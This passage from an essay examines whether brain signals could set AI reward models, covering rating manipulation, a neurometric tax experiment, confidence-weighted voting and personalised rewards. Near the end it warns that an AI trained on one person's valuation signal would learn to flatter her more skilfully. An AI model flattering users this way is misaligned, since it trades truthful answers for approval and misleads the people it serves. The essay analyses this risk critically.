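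The best argument for using brain signals here is that a measure of preference strength could break the tie, since the limit applies to methods that use only choices. The measure needn't be accurate for each person. If random errors average out and the average signal rises in proportion to average utility, enough recordings would identify the special reply. The danger is an error that affects one side more than the other. If the equipment records the forty people's signals at less than half their true strength, perhaps because more of them have hair that lifts the electrodes off the scalp, X wins the original example and nothing in the data looks wrong.

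### Making honesty pay

When a reward takes into account how strongly people feel, they have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she answers honestly, the average is 5, but if she answers 0, it is 4, which is closer to the 3 she wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people whose choices train an ordinary reward model have a similar incentive to misreport, because the training implicitly combines their choices by Borda count, which can be manipulated in this way.

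Using the median would stop her, since the median rating is 6 whatever she says. But exaggeration fails because the median doesn't depend on how far anyone is from the middle, which means it also leaves out how strongly people feel. In the 60/40 example, the median person mildly prefers X, so X wins even if the forty would find it unbearable.

*Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich et al., 2009) tested another way to discourage lying, using brain data. In the experiment, groups decided whether to buy a good that would benefit every member. Economists would like a rule for such decisions under which the group buys the good exactly when it is worth more than it costs, honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do, members' taxes cover the cost, and nobody expects to lose by taking part. They had already proved that no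 rule based only on what people report can have all four properties.

At the start of each round, a volunteer in the scanner saw what the good was worth to her, either a low value of $0 to $2 or a high value of $8 to $10. The figure appeared alone on the screen so that the researchers could later use her brain activity at that moment to classify the value as high or low. She then saw the size of her group, between 5 and 25 people, and the cost of the good, $5 per member. Finally, she reported a high or a low value. The group got the good if the reported values added up to more than the cost. Her tax depended on both her report and the decoder's classification, and she paid more if the two disagreed.

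A simplified version shows why honesty can pay even when the decoder is poor. Suppose that lying would save her an amount s, that a mismatch costs her a fine m, and that the decoder is right with probability q. An honest report leads to a mismatch with probability 1 − q, and a lie with probability q. Honesty is the better bet when

(2q − 1) × m > s

If the decoder is right 60% of the time, the fine must be more than five times what a person could gain by lying. Honest people would pay it 40% of the time, when the decoder is wrong about them. In the experiment, the rules shared any surplus equally among the group.

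In a preliminary test with 14 people, the decoder was right 60% of the time, and the researchers told the ten people in the main experiment this figure. For those ten, it was right 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which is not clearly better than guessing. They estimated its accuracy at 64%. They were almost always honest, misreporting low values 3.5% of the time and high values 0.5% of the time. Their groups achieved 93% of the greatest possible gain, compared with a calculated 23% for the best rule that doesn't use brain data.

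Participants were honest because of what they believed about the decoder, and they got no feedback until the experiment was over. Under the rules, someone with a high value does better by lying if the decoder is less than 55% accurate, and people with high and low values can both expect to gain from taking part only if it is more than about 60% accurate. Participants who were tested with the same decoder every week would eventually notice how often it was wrong. The decoder's task was also unusually easy to set up, since the researchers assigned the values themselves and the two amounts were far apart.

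People could also learn to control their responses. Krajbich accepts that the method might fail if people could interfere with the scan, but points out that they earn more when the decoder is accurate. That holds for people who report honestly, but someone who intends to lie would want the scan to agree with the lie, and could perhaps achieve this by thinking about a small sum of money while looking at a large one. In a 2011 study by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues, people reduced the accuracy of fMRI lie detection from 100% to 33% by making tiny, hidden finger and toe movements. Other experiments have trained people to raise activity in chosen brain regions by showing them the activity as it happens. If a developer used signals to set an AI's reward over many years, people with a lot at stake would have time to practise.

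In his doctoral thesis, Krajbich (2011) argues that any informative signal of value could replace fMRI in such a rule, and the earlier paper suggests pupil size or facial muscle activity. Replacing fMRI would make the method much cheaper. But a rule based on weak signals has to use large fines, and people who particularly dislike losing money might refuse to take part. The thesis tests such rules for people who dislike risks and losses. *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design* (Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel, 2017) describes the earlier successes as coming from simple settings.

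Even a perfect version would be a poor model for rating sessions. In the experiment, a mismatch meant that the participant had lied or the decoder had made a mistake. In a rating session, Ana may truthfully say she prefers the accurate reply while her correctly decoded valuation signal is stronger for the flattering one. A company that cut her pay for every mismatch would teach her to give whatever answer seemed to match the signal, so her ratings would no longer be independent evidence of what she thinks.

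### Weighting votes by confidence

Brain signals can also set how much each vote counts. In an experiment published in 2017, Davide Valeriani, Riccardo Poli and Caterina Cinel showed ten people crowded displays for a quarter of a second each and asked whether a target was present. A classifier used the participants' EEG, eye movements and response times to estimate their confidence in each answer. The researchers then combined the answers as if the participants had voted in groups, giving more weight to confident votes. For most group sizes, the weighted vote was right significantly more often than an ordinary majority vote.

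There is a good theoretical reason for this. If voters make independent mistakes and voter i is right with probability qᵢ, the best weight for her vote is

wᵢ = ln[qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)]

A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. If a group has one 90% voter and two 60% voters, it should always follow the 90% voter, which makes it right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right only 79% of the time.

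Conitzer and colleagues note that such weights violate anonymity, the usual democratic requirement that everyone's vote count equally, but they think this might sometimes be justified in AI development. The weights seem easy to justify when nurses are checking whether a recommended dose is correct. The target in Valeriani's display was either present or absent, so the researchers could train the classifier on right and wrong answers.

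When people disagree about values, there may be no correct answers to train on, and a person's confidence in a preference doesn't show how strong it is. If sixty people mildly prefer X and forty strongly prefer Y, all of them may be completely sure of their preferences, and weighting by confidence would still leave X ahead by 60 to 40. It could also discount the people with most at stake. A daughter deciding whether to sedate her frightened mother may hesitate because both options matter so much to her, while a member of staff who wants an early night may have no doubts. Donoso's suggestion of using confidence signals to weight ratings by reliability would therefore work best for questions of fact.

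### A separate reward for each person

A developer can avoid much of this by not pooling people's signals. In the 60/40 example, a chatbot that gave X to the sixty and Y to the forty would give everyone their favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses a similar case with two equally common types of user. One type values the first reply at 1 and the second at 0, and the other does the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of 0.5, while one that is given each user's type can achieve 1.

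Personal rewards suit brain signals partly because the developer only has to compare Ana's response to one reply with her response to another, so it doesn't matter whether her skull is thicker than Rosa's.

In 2021, Keith Davis and colleagues, who also did the experiment on attractive faces, used preferences decoded from EEG for collaborative filtering. This is the method that online shops use to recommend products liked by people with similar tastes. In a common version, the system describes person i by a list of numbers pᵢ and item o by a list qₒ, and predicts her preference by multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

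predicted preference = pᵢ · qₒ

The researchers found that preferences decoded from the brain could replace ratings or clicks as the system's input. With a few recordings of a user and many of other people, a chatbot could use the same approach to predict how she would respond to a new reply.

A personal reward still depends on who else took part, because the system learns the items' numbers from everyone's data. It can only represent tastes found among the people recorded. If nobody else shares a user's sense of humour, the system will probably predict that she finds the same things funny as people who resemble her in other ways.

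Brodkey and colleagues propose a compromise, a single policy that adapts to the groups a user belongs to, which can overlap. The policy gives every group at once the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and it does better when a group's members agree. The researchers tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the group that did worst averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

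The developer must list the groups in advance, though, so someone still has to decide which differences between people deserve attention. To give a group that makes up 5% of users the same guarantee as the whole population, the developer also needs data from about 20 times as many people in total. Developers can afford to collect clicks from that many people, but they can't yet afford to scan that many brains.

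Giving each person what they respond to can also be bad for them. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised systems may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. An AI trained on a reward fitted to Ana's valuation signal would flatter her more skilfully than one trained on a reward fitted to a crowd, because it would learn which kind of praise she likes.

A more basic limit of personalised AI is that many choices affect several people at once. Conitzer and colleagues compare personalised AI to friends who disagree about dinner and eat at different restaurants. A government that wants one system for all its citizens can't do this, and separate systems with different goals may conflict. In the care home, the AI can suggest a different film to each resident, but the corridor lights are either on or off for everyone. If the night staff's personal AI recommends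 a sedative and the resident's recommends against it, someone has to decide between them, and neither reward contains a rule for doing so.

Sen showed in 1970 that even choices that look private can cause this problem. His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first man is a prude who wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second man enjoy it. The second man would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to. If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the second man reads it and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

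Most people would say that what the second man reads is none of the prude's business. A developer who gives each person a separate reward in effect applies that judgement to everything. This is reasonable for novels, but a resident's daughter may respond just as strongly to news that the staff have sedated her mother, and she has a much better claim to be heard than the prude does. The two brain responses could look the same, so the developer would need other grounds for deciding which one counts.
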